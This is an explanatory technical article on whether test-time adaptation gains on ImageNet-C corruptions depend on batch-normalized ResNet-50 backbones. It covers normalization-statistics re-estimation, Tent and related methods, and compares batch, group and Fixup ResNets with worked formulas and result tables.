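# Test-time adaptation on image corruptions: do the gains depend on batch-normalized ResNets?

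## What is test-time adaptation, and what is in dispute about its gains?

Test-time adaptation is a group of machine-learning methods that change a trained model while it is in use, using only the unlabeled inputs it receives. Researchers have developed it largely for image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. These classifiers usually do well on photographs that resemble their training set and much worse on blurry, noisy or badly lit ones. Test-time adaptation is meant to recover some of the lost accuracy without collecting labels or retraining from scratch.

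Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained classifier using the unlabeled pictures it is given to classify. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, might receive pictures from a camera whose faulty sensor adds heavy grain. The pictures arrive without labels in batches of, say, 64. The classifier predicts a class for each picture in the first batch, then the adaptation method computes some quantity from those same 64 pictures and uses it to adjust the network slightly before the second batch arrives. After a few hundred batches, the network may be considerably better at classifying grainy pictures than it was at the end of training, or it may be worse.

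In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) called the strict form of this setting fully test-time adaptation, in which the method has only the network's parameters and the unlabeled test images. Fine-tuning needs labels for the new images, and domain adaptation needs the original training images as well as the new ones. In the usual online protocol, the network processes each batch once, must produce its predictions promptly, and is reset to its original state before the next type of corruption. The backbone is the pretrained network a method starts from, and the unadapted baseline is the backbone's error on the shifted images before any adaptation.

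The best-known gains in test-time adaptation come from testing one backbone on artificially corrupted images. That backbone is ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with batch normalization layers. The question is how much of the gains would remain with a different backbone.

### ImageNet-C and its scales

The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this benchmark, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Each corruption is applied at five severities, giving 75 altered copies of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four categories (noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Under the benchmark's rules, a network should not train on them.

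Their summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images a network gets wrong on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\text{mCE} = 100 \times \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, scores 100 by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by its errors because some corruptions are harder than others (fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does), and they noted that any other baseline would have worked. An mCE is therefore not a percentage of images and can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network, scored 104.4.

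Much of the adaptation literature instead reports top-1 error at severity 5, which is the plain share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong, averaged over the 15 corruptions at the harshest level only. A third measure averages this plain error over all five severities. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives it next to mCE, and the 44.0% error that Wang and colleagues reported for Tent, their adaptation method, is also this measure.

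Results on these different scales can't be compared directly. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, a drop of 14.5 points. In the same experiment, plain error over all severities fell from 60.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 11.5 points. The drop at severity 5 would be different again, and no fixed factor converts the other figures to it, because it leaves out the four milder levels and, unlike mCE, isn't divided by AlexNet's error. Even on a single scale, small differences between papers deserve little weight, because research groups have prepared the images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* mentions.

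### Three ways to normalize

The argument about backbones is largely an argument about normalization layers. Such a layer rescales the numbers passing through a network so that they have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, put the common types into one notation. For a value $x_i$ inside the network,

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

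$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_i} x_k, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_i}(x_k - \mu_i)^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, also called affine parameters, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $m$ is the number of values in the set $S_i$. The types differ only in that set. Each value has an image index $N$, a channel index $C$ (a channel is the map of responses of one learned filter) and a position in the image. With $C$ channels split into $G$ groups, the sets are:

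$$\text{Batch: } S_i = \{k \mid k_C = i_C\}$$

$$\text{Layer: } S_i = \{k \mid k_N = i_N\}$$

$$\text{Group: } S_i = \left\{k \;\middle|\; k_N = i_N,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{k_C}{C/G} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \tfrac{i_C}{C/G} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

Batch normalization (BN) pools one channel across every image in the batch. Layer normalization (LN) pools all channels of a single image. Group normalization (GN) pools a block of neighboring channels of a single image, and by default it divides the channels into 32 blocks. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. They use layer normalization more narrowly, across the features of one token.

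Only BN stores statistics from the training images. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, fixed the mean and variance after training at values estimated from the training set, so that a deployed network's output would depend only on its input and not on the other images in the batch. The layer is then a fixed linear transform, and Wu and He even say that no normalization takes place at test time. They also point out that the stored values may no longer fit when the data change. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, write that LN performs "exactly the same computation at training and test times". The same is true of GN.

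A BN network given pictures from the grainy camera therefore still normalizes its values with statistics from clean photographs, while a GN or LN network computes new statistics from each picture. All three kinds of network have a $\gamma$ and a $\beta$ that an adaptation method could adjust.

### What the methods change

Statistics re-estimation is the simplest family. It replaces BN's stored mean and variance with values computed on test images, and it trains nothing. Because a handful of images gives a poor estimate, Schneider and colleagues blend the old mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ test images:

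$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

They treat the variance the same way. $N$ is a chosen number that sets how many images' worth of weight the old statistics keep. When $N = 0$, the old statistics have no weight.

Entropy minimization goes further and trains some parameters on the test stream. Tent, the standard method, minimizes the entropy of the network's predictions,

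$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

where $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share, so minimizing it makes the network more confident. The reasoning is that confidence and correctness go together: on a corrupted version of the small-image dataset CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found lower error among predictions with lower entropy. Tent changes only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which amount to less than 1% of the parameters, and each update takes effect from the next batch on.

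On a batch-normalized network such as ResNet-50, Tent minimizes entropy and also replaces the stored normalization statistics with estimates from each test batch. On a vision transformer, it only minimizes entropy. Comparing Tent across the two backbones is therefore less like-for-like than it looks.

A different approach treats the network's own best guesses as if they were labels. In Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, the final classifying layer stays frozen and the rest of the network trains on such pseudo-labels. Raw guesses are unreliable under a shift. An image of the second class with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would, under entropy minimization, be pushed toward full confidence in the first class. Liang and colleagues therefore compute a center for each class among the test images' features and label each image by its nearest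 center. They add an entropy term and a diversity term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{p}_k \log \hat{p}_k$$

in which $\hat{p}_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over the test images and $K$ is the number of classes. The term is lowest when the predictions, taken together, spread evenly over the classes. Without it a network could reach a perfect entropy score by giving every image the same label with full confidence, a failure known as collapse. The price is an assumption that the classes are about equally common, which a camera pointed at a dog park would not satisfy.

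Feature alignment requires preparation before deployment. In *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2022) pass the training images through the trained network once and save the mean and higher moments of its last features, along with a mean for each class. At test time, their loss penalizes the distance between these saved values and those of the current batch, using pseudo-labels to assign the test images to classes. A vision transformer's own layers do not store such statistics about the training data, so the method supplies them separately. This relaxes the rule that only the model and the test images are available. Kojima and colleagues argue that a few summary statistics are small and carry little sensitive information, and that BN networks already include such statistics.

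Self-supervised test-time training intervenes earliest, by changing how the network is first trained. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a Y-shaped network whose shared lower layers feed two branches. One branch classifies the image, and the other predicts whether it has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation labels don't require human annotation, so the network can also train on this task at test time. For each test image, the method takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, which update the shared layers, and then classifies the image. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes for later images.

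### Three claims to test

An adaptation result can be reported as an absolute gain, which is the number of percentage points of error removed, or as a relative error reduction, which is that gain divided by the unadapted baseline's error. A method that lowers one network's error from 80% to 60% and another's from 40% to 30% has absolute gains of 20 and 10 points, but a relative reduction of 25% in both cases. Published percentages do not always follow this definition. Wang and colleagues report an 18% relative improvement for Tent over re-estimation alone, which had 49.9% error. By the definition used here, Tent's 44.0% error is a 12% reduction from 49.9%, and the 42.3% error of its slower offline version is a 15% reduction.

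The choice of backbone can outweigh all of this. Kojima and colleagues report their best ImageNet-C result, 19.8% error, with BeiT-L16, a large pretrained vision transformer, and compare it with an earlier best of 44.0%, from Tent on a ResNet-50. Some of the 24-point difference must come from the transformer, since larger models tend to be more robust even without adaptation, as Kojima and colleagues note. In *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) blame outdated backbones, ambiguous settings and inconsistent tuning for the field's contradictory conclusions. They ask whether test-time adaptation becomes "a false proposition" once the backbone changes.

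That suspicion contains at least three separate claims, and a result can support one while refuting another.

**The gains repair a defect peculiar to batch normalization.** On this view, BN networks do badly on corrupted images because their stored statistics are out of date, and adaptation mostly updates them. This is true by construction for statistics re-estimation, since networks with group or layer normalization (GN or LN) have no stored statistics to update. For methods that train parameters, the view has to be tested. The cleanest experiment would adapt two networks that differ only in their normalization layers. Such pairs exist. Wu and He's ResNet-50 had 23.6% error on clean ImageNet images with BN and 24.1% with GN. If adaptation cut the GN network's error on corrupted images by about the same proportion as the BN network's, the claim would fail. Early work already gave reason for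 doubt. Sun and colleagues used GN throughout, because batches made of copies of one image give poor BN statistics, and their online version still more than tripled accuracy on many severity-5 corruptions of ImageNet, though the starting accuracy was very low.

**The gains shrink as the unadapted baseline improves.** In absolute points, this is partly arithmetic, since a network with 20% error cannot gain 25 points. Relative error reduction is a better test. If adaptation removes a quarter of the error from both weak and strong networks, the weak baseline only made the absolute gain larger. If it removes a quarter from the weak network but a twentieth from the strong one, adaptation was mostly making up for poor training. A relative reduction that held steady or grew as the backbones improved would count against the claim. The backbones should share an architecture, because a modern vision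 transformer differs from a ResNet-50 in normalization, size and often pretraining data.

**Adaptation destabilizes networks without batch normalization.** The evidence for this claim is mixed. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with group normalization (GN) or layer normalization (LN) were more stable than those with batch normalization (BN) when batches were small, corruptions were mixed or classes were unevenly distributed. But it also found that entropy minimization could make GN and LN networks collapse, especially under severe corruption. The claim therefore looks too general and probably needs to specify a method and a corruption severity. Even the narrower claim would be false if GN and LN networks adapted at least as reliably as BN networks on the same streams, with the same method and equally careful tuning.

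Unstable adaptation can also look like no gain when results are averaged. Suppose a GN network improves by 10 points on twelve corruptions and collapses on the other three, losing 40 points on each. Its average gain over ImageNet-C is zero, the same as it would be for a network with no defect to repair. Separate results for each corruption are needed to tell the two cases apart.

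## Why does a batch-normalized ResNet-50 lose and regain so much accuracy?

A ResNet-50 with batch normalization classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only about 18% of images in ImageNet-C at severity 5. In *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), re-estimating the normalization statistics without training raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 31.7%, and Tent raised it to 42.9%. These gains are large for methods that leave every convolutional filter unchanged.

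### From corrupted pixels to badly scaled activations

The first layer of a ResNet-50 slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels $x_k$ under it by learned weights $w_k$ and adds up the products to get a response $r = \sum_k w_k x_k$. The responses of one filter make up a channel, and the next BN layer stores one mean and one variance per channel.

Simple corruptions change these two numbers in predictable ways:

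- Adding a constant $b$ to every pixel, which brightens the picture, moves the channel's mean by $b\sum_k w_k$.
- Shrinking the contrast by a factor $c$ multiplies the standard deviation by $c$, at least for a filter whose weights sum to zero, as those of an edge detector roughly do.
- Independent noise of variance $s^2$ in each pixel leaves the mean alone and raises the variance by $s^2\sum_k w_k^2$.
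- Blur wipes out fine detail, so a filter that picks up fine detail responds weakly everywhere and its variance falls.

Real corrupted images follow these rules only approximately, partly because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white.

The BN layer still subtracts the stored mean and divides by the stored standard deviation. On clean photographs, this gives each channel a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. Suppose the stored values for one channel are 0 and 1, but on corrupted photographs the channel has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The layer then leaves the channel unchanged, so it enters the next step with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

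That next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With a learned scale of 1 and a shift of 0, roughly half of the channel's values on clean images are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. On the corrupted images, zero lies 3.75 standard deviations below the mean, so almost every value is positive and the channel is active nearly everywhere instead of only where its pattern appears.

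The next convolution combines this channel with others, using weights fitted to the clean ranges during training. Its output is therefore distorted too, and the BN layer after it subtracts another stored mean that no longer fits. A ResNet-50 has 53 BN layers, and the errors can build up through all of them. Schneider and colleagues describe the normalized range as an assumption that all later layers depend on.

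The damage varies across layers. Schneider and colleagues measured the largest shifts in their ResNet-50 in the early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the resolution of the channels. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, found a different pattern in a 40-layer WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a weight for each channel that sets how much it relies on test statistics instead of stored ones, and the weights decreased from the shallow layers to the deep ones. Their explanation is that an image's style, which a corruption alters, mostly affects shallow layers, while deep layers mostly carry its content.

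Apart from the difference in networks, the two findings may be compatible. A late layer's statistics can shift a lot just because errors have accumulated in the layers before it, and they would shift less once those earlier layers were back in range. Wang and colleagues describe re-estimation as computing new statistics for each layer in turn during the forward pass, so each layer's statistics come from inputs that the earlier layers have already rescaled.

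### One channel, three sets of statistics

The blend that Schneider and colleagues use gives the stored statistics a weight of $w = N/(N+n)$ and the test statistics the rest. With a pseudo-sample size of $N$ and $n$ test images, the blended mean and variance are

$$\bar{\mu} = w\,\mu_s + (1-w)\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = w\,\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_t^2$$

A very large $N$ gives back the unadapted network, and $N=0$ is full re-estimation.

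Take the channel from before, with stored mean 0 and variance 1, test mean 1.5 and test standard deviation 0.4, and follow one activation of 1.9 through it. With the stored statistics, it maps to

$$\frac{1.9-0}{1} = 1.9$$

With $N=16$ and $n=64$, the stored statistics have a weight of 0.2 and the test statistics 0.8. The blended mean is $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ and the blended variance is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.16 = 0.328$, so the activation maps to

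$$\frac{1.9-1.2}{\sqrt{0.328}} \approx 1.22$$

With full re-estimation it maps to

$$\frac{1.9-1.5}{0.4} = 1.0$$

This activation is exactly one standard deviation above the mean for the corrupted images, so its normalized value should be 1. Only full re-estimation of the statistics produces that value. With the stored statistics, the later layers receive a value almost twice as large.

Discarding the stored statistics has a cost, because a mean computed from a few images is noisy. If the test images are independent draws, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

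$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 + \frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma_t^2$$

The left term is the error from keeping an outdated mean, and the right term is sampling noise. Both appear in the bounds that Schneider and colleagues derive for choosing $N$. For the example channel with 64 test images, the total is about 0.092 with $N=16$ and 0.0025 with $N=0$. With only eight test images and a channel that the corruption barely affects (test mean 0.1, standard deviation 1), the total is about 0.018 with $N=16$ and 0.125 with $N=0$, so keeping the old statistics reduces the error. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 test images.

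One value of $N$ for the whole network has to be a compromise between such channels, so Lim and colleagues use per-channel weights, which they fit on augmented training images before deployment. They also add a term to the blended variance for the distance between the two means, as the variance of a pooled sample requires. On a ResNet-50 at severity 5 with batches of 64, error was 77.9% when blending with $N=128$, 74.2% with full re-estimation and 72.2% with their per-channel weights. At that batch size, relying heavily on the stored statistics was 3.7 points worse than dropping them, and per-channel weights reduced error by another two points.

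### How much re-estimation recovers

The standard evidence comes from Schneider and colleagues, who in 2020 took the pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision, a widely used library, and recomputed only its BN statistics, using all the images with the same corruption and severity. This lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 62.2.

Much smaller samples gave a good part of the benefit. With eight images and a suitable $N$, the mCE was 65.0, which is about 80% of the full improvement. With a single image and $N=16$, it was 71.4. The image then has a weight of only 1/17 in the blend, but BN also pools over positions, so one image supplies 12,544 responses per channel in the first layer of a ResNet-50, though only 49 per channel in the last. Without the stored statistics, the network needed around eight images to match its unadapted score, and the gains leveled off after 16 to 32.

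Other BN networks also improve with adaptation, but usually by less than ResNet-50. Schneider and colleagues repeated the test on all 25 pretrained models in torchvision, including DenseNets, MobileNets, Inception networks and VGG networks, with statistics from 2,000 images and $N=0$. The mCE improved in every family, typically by around 10 points, compared with 14.5 for ResNet-50. The deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 started from better scores of 69.0 and 69.3 and gained 9.9 and 11.3 points, or 14% and 16%, against 19% for ResNet-50. The most-studied backbone therefore gained the most of these three ResNets, but three networks are too few to establish a trend. The gains of networks with robust training or very large pretraining sets need separate treatment.

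A control experiment supports the explanation that re-estimation works because the images in a batch share statistics. Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, so that no single mean and variance could fit a whole batch. Re-estimation then made almost no difference, lowering the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Rescaling a channel also can't help much if the features themselves lead to the wrong class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs on which ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s perform at chance level, the error stayed above 99% after re-estimation.

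They also compared the size of the statistical shift with the error. Their measure was the Wasserstein distance, which for a single channel with bell-shaped distributions is

$$W = \sqrt{(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2 + (\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2}$$

For the example channel, this distance is about 1.62 with the stored statistics, 0.35 with the blend and 0 after full re-estimation. A normalized version of the distance, averaged over the network's layers, correlated with the unadapted error across corruptions, especially within each of the four categories of corruption. A straight line fitted to a single corruption predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 points, but a line fitted to another corruption in the same category was typically off by 5 to 15 points.

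This correlation is weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because the distance between clean and corrupted statistics also predicted the error of adapted networks, whose BN layers no longer used the clean statistics. A severe corruption both shifts the statistics and destroys information, so the distance partly measures the corruption's severity.

In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, the network's accuracy was about 76.1% on clean images, 39.2% on corrupted ones and 50.7% on corrupted ones after re-estimation. Replacing the statistics therefore restored 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost, or a little under a third. Schneider and colleagues conclude that differences in the means and variances can mostly explain the loss of accuracy, but outdated statistics account for a minority of the loss measured here. Some of the rest may be impossible for any method to recover, because a heavily corrupted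 picture contains less information.

More recently, Sreeram and colleagues found that re-estimation alone raised accuracy at severity 5 from 18.2% to 31.7%. This gain of 13.6 points restored slightly less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. Schneider and colleagues found a gain of 11.5 points over all severities in 2020. The newer experiment supports the direction and rough size of that result, although it measured only the harshest level and used a single random seed.

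The results behind the average vary widely between corruptions. For impulse noise (scattered pixels forced to extreme values), accuracy rose from 2.6% to 16.7%, and for brightness from 59.1% to 65.3%. For defocus blur, it fell from 17.9% to 15.1%. A possible reason is that blur leaves some channels with almost no useful signal. Re-estimation still brings those channels back to unit variance, which amplifies whatever is left in them. The noise of a 64-image estimate adds to the harm.

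Re-estimating the normalization statistics undoes a pure change of scale, yet it raised accuracy on low-contrast images only from 5.4% to 16.9%. Image files store whole-number pixel values, so a picture with very little contrast keeps only a few distinguishable shades, and no rescaling inside the network can bring back the missing ones.

### What gradient updates add

Re-estimation gives every channel the same variance, whether that variance comes from the object in the picture or from the corruption. If the useful signal in a channel has a variance of 1 and noise adds a variance of 4, re-estimation scales the total to 1, but the signal still makes up only a fifth of it. A method that can also change the learned scale $\gamma$ could turn this channel down and rely more on cleaner ones. Tent adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make predictions more confident, but its objective does not directly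 identify the noisy channels.

On a BN network, Tent combines re-estimation with gradient updates, so comparing it with re-estimation alone on the same network shows how much the updates add. Sreeram and colleagues made this comparison on one ResNet-50, using batches of 64 and resetting the network before each corruption. Accuracy rose from 18.2% to 31.7% with re-estimation and to 42.9% with Tent. Re-estimation accounted for 13.6 of the 24.7 points gained, and the gradient updates for the other 11.2. On defocus blur, re-estimation alone lowered accuracy, while Tent raised it to 27.7%, above that of the unadapted network.

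Experiments on small images give a different split. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of a ten-class dataset. Over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, re-estimation raised accuracy by 12.2 points and Tent by 13.3. They note that the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. But those intervals mostly reflect how much the corruptions differ, and Tent's average was higher at every severity.

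The table converts the severity-5 results to error rates. Its last column gives the part of Tent's total gain that re-estimation achieves alone.

| Measured by | Network and test images | Unadapted error | Re-estimated | Tent | Share from re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sreeram and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 81.8% | 68.3% | 57.1% | 55% |
| Lim and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 93.3% | 74.2% | 66.6% | 71% |
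| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-26, CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-26, CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 89% |
| Guha Majumdar and Saha | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10-C | 43.5% | 20.4% | 18.6% | 93% |

The two ImageNet-C rows should agree more closely than they do. Lim and colleagues report an unusually high unadapted error, and their adapted errors are also higher, so their images or their pretrained network probably differed. The results of Sreeram and colleagues are safer to rely on, since their starting accuracy of 18% matches the figure they cite from earlier work. The gradient updates seem to matter less when the milder severities are included. Wang and colleagues reported 44.0% error for Tent, which is 5.3 points lower than the 49.3% that Schneider and colleagues reached by re-estimation. Re-estimation itself lowered the error by 11.5 points,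 although the comparison combines numbers from two different groups.

The length of the test stream probably explains part of the gap between ImageNet-C and CIFAR. New normalization statistics help from the first batch, whereas Tent takes one small step per batch and needs many batches to have much effect. Tent had 50 batches per condition in Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment and 781 in Sreeram and colleagues' experiment.

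Sreeram and colleagues also ran Tent under time limits, and its accuracy rose with the number of batches it processed. Over roughly the first 18 batches of each corruption, Tent averaged 32.1%, hardly better than re-estimation. It averaged 40.3% when a fast stream of images let it process only about 322 batches per corruption, and 42.9% over the full 781. The share of the gain that comes from re-estimation therefore depends on how long the network has been adapting.

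How much the updates add beyond re-estimating the statistics also depends on the training objective. EATA is a variant of Tent that updates only on images with fairly confident and non-redundant predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha's implementation differed from plain re-estimation by an average of 0.09 points, so its apparent gain came almost entirely from the new statistics. ETA uses the same kind of filter without EATA's safeguard against forgetting, but on ImageNet-C Sreeram and colleagues measured its accuracy at 48.4%, well above Tent's. The most accurate method they tested, CMF (2024), reached 49.1%, and its updates contributed 17.4 points, more than re-estimation did.

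The methods that add accuracy also take longer to run. On the graphics card that Sreeram and colleagues used, the unadapted network took 38.7 milliseconds per batch, re-estimation took 41.1 and Tent took 97.1.

### Gradient updates with the training statistics left in place

These splits measure the gain from re-estimation first, then the additional gain from the updates. The opposite order would measure the updates first, keeping the stored statistics and training only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If the two gains were independent, the updates should still help.

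In principle, changing only a BN layer's scale and shift can reproduce any re-estimation of its statistics, because the layer is a fixed linear function when it uses stored statistics. In the example channel, $\gamma$ would need to go from 1 to 2.5 and $\beta$ from 0 to −3.75. The activation of 1.9 then maps to $2.5 \times 1.9 - 3.75 = 1.0$, the same value that re-estimation gives.

As a sanity check, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent and several pseudo-labeling methods on ResNets that kept their training-time statistics, updating only the affine parameters. The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at severity 3, in batches of 200. Every method lost its gain, and Wu and colleagues put the degradation at roughly 15% to 50%. They infer that test-time statistics are essential to all the methods they tried.

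One reason is probably that the steps are too small. Wu and colleagues kept the usual learning rate of 0.001 and used Adam, an optimizer that typically moves a parameter by about the learning rate at each step, so a shift of 3.75 would take thousands of steps. Meanwhile, badly scaled activations cause the network to make many wrong predictions, and entropy minimization makes it more confident in those predictions. Wu and colleagues didn't change the other settings in this check, so a larger learning rate or a longer stream might still work better.

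Sreeram and colleagues also showed how closely the updated parameters depend on the statistics. After about 18 batches, they froze the network and classified the remaining images using the running statistics gathered so far. Tent's accuracy dropped from 32.1% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. They attribute the drop to statistics that had not had time to settle. SHOT-IM, which combines entropy minimization with a diversity term, stayed at 32.2% after freezing, which they attribute to the training-time running statistics it retains. Keeping some of the old statistics is therefore not always harmful.

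In a BN network, therefore, the 11.2 points that Tent adds depend on re-estimating the normalization statistics, at least at the usual settings. This doesn't show what the same updates would do in a network with group or layer normalization, which has no outdated statistics to correct.

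## What remains of the gain when batch normalization is replaced in a ResNet?

Re-estimating the normalization statistics has no effect on a network with group normalization, because its layers already compute the mean and variance from each input image.

This makes a GN ResNet a good test of the claim that adaptation repairs a defect specific to BN. If outdated statistics were the whole problem, a GN network, which stores none, should handle corrupted images about as well as a BN network does after its statistics are re-estimated.

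### What group normalization corrects

GN is coarser than re-estimation because the channels in a group share one mean and one variance. With 32 groups, each group has two channels in the first layer of a ResNet-50 and 64 in the widest layers.

Suppose the example channel from before shares a group with one other channel, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images. If a corruption gives both of them a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, GN restores both exactly. But suppose the corruption changes only the first channel. The mean and variance of the group are then

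$$\mu = \frac{1.5 + 0}{2} = 0.75, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{0.16 + 1}{2} + 0.75^2 \approx 1.14$$

After normalization, the first channel has a mean of about 0.70 instead of 0. The second channel, which the corruption did not affect, has a mean of about −0.70. Re-estimated BN statistics would have restored the first channel and left the second unchanged.

GN should therefore help most with corruptions that affect all channels similarly, such as a loss of contrast. It should help less with blur, which weakens the responses of filters for fine detail but not those of other filters.

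### ResNets trained without batch normalization

Schneider and colleagues trained ResNets of three depths with GN, and another three with Fixup, which scales down the initial weights so that a deep residual network can learn without normalization layers. The table gives their mCE on ImageNet-C. The last two columns give the improvement from each replacement as a share of the improvement from re-estimation.

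| Network | BN | GN | Fixup | BN, re-estimated | GN's share | Fixup's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.2 | 30% | 32% |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 14% | 8% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 58.0 | 35% | 15% |

For ResNet-50, the calculation for GN is

$$\frac{76.7 - 72.4}{76.7 - 62.2} = \frac{4.3}{14.5} \approx 30\%$$

Replacing BN with GN gives between a seventh and about a third of the improvement from re-estimating BN statistics, leaving the GN networks 7.4 to 10.2 points behind the re-estimated BN networks. These shares don't precisely separate the causes of the improvement, because GN also changes what a network learns in training. But they would be close to 100% if re-estimation only corrected a weakness that ResNets without BN don't have.

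The Fixup results are informative because a Fixup network has no normalization statistics, whether stored or computed from the image. An unadapted BN network is equivalent to a network without normalization layers, because its statistics are fixed and each BN layer is therefore a linear transform that can be merged into the neighboring convolution without changing the outputs. Neither network corrects badly scaled activations as they pass from layer to layer, so it makes sense that both do poorly on corrupted images.

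Schneider and colleagues similarly argue that BN is not the reason networks are vulnerable to corruptions, and that networks without it probably suffer the same internal shift. In a BN network, part of the shift shows up in means and variances that are easy to replace, while in the others the weights absorb it, which makes it harder to correct. They infer this from the scores, and direct measurements of activations inside the GN and Fixup networks would be stronger evidence. Still, it explains why the GN networks fall so far short of the BN networks with re-estimated statistics.

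Re-estimation adds information from other images with the same corruption. The re-estimated BN network therefore lost its lead when Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions. Its error was 60.9%, compared with 57.3% for the GN network and 56.8% for the Fixup network.

### Gradient updates on a GN ResNet-50

A GN layer still has a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that a method can train. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, compared seven ways of training these parameters on a GN ResNet-50. They used ImageNet-C at severity 5, showed the images one at a time in random order, and reset the network before each corruption.

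*Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports a 69.4% error for an unadapted GN ResNet-50, or 30.6% accuracy. The two experiments probably used the same weights, since their results are close for the methods they share. Tent reached 25.2% accuracy in one and 24.1% in the other, and SAR, Niu and colleagues' stabilized form of entropy minimization, reached 34.2% and 35.9%.

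| Method | Accuracy | Change in points | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | −6.5 | −9% |
| SAR | 35.9% | +5.3 | 8% |
| EATA | 38.2% | +7.6 | 11% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | +12.3 | 18% |
| SaTeen | 45.2% | +14.6 | 21% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | +16.3 | 23% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | +19.0 | 27% |

Tent made the network worse, mainly because it collapsed on some corruptions. The other six methods improved it, and they differ largely in which images they learn from:

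- DeYO (2024) learns from a confident prediction only if shuffling the patches of the image makes the predicted class less probable, which suggests that the prediction depended on the object's shape.
- ReCAP (2025) judges an image by how confident and consistent the predictions are across a small region around its features, instead of at a single point.
- OriTTA, which Hwang and colleagues introduced, learns from an image only if its features lie near a target point for the predicted class.

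OriTTA computes its target points before deployment, from the weights of the final classification layer and one synthetic image per class. The last features of a ResNet-50 have 2,048 dimensions, but the differences between 1,000 class scores depend on only 999 of them. A corruption can shift the features far along the other 1,049 without changing any prediction, so OriTTA excludes those dimensions when it measures distances. Without this step, its accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on average and by 10.7 on fog.

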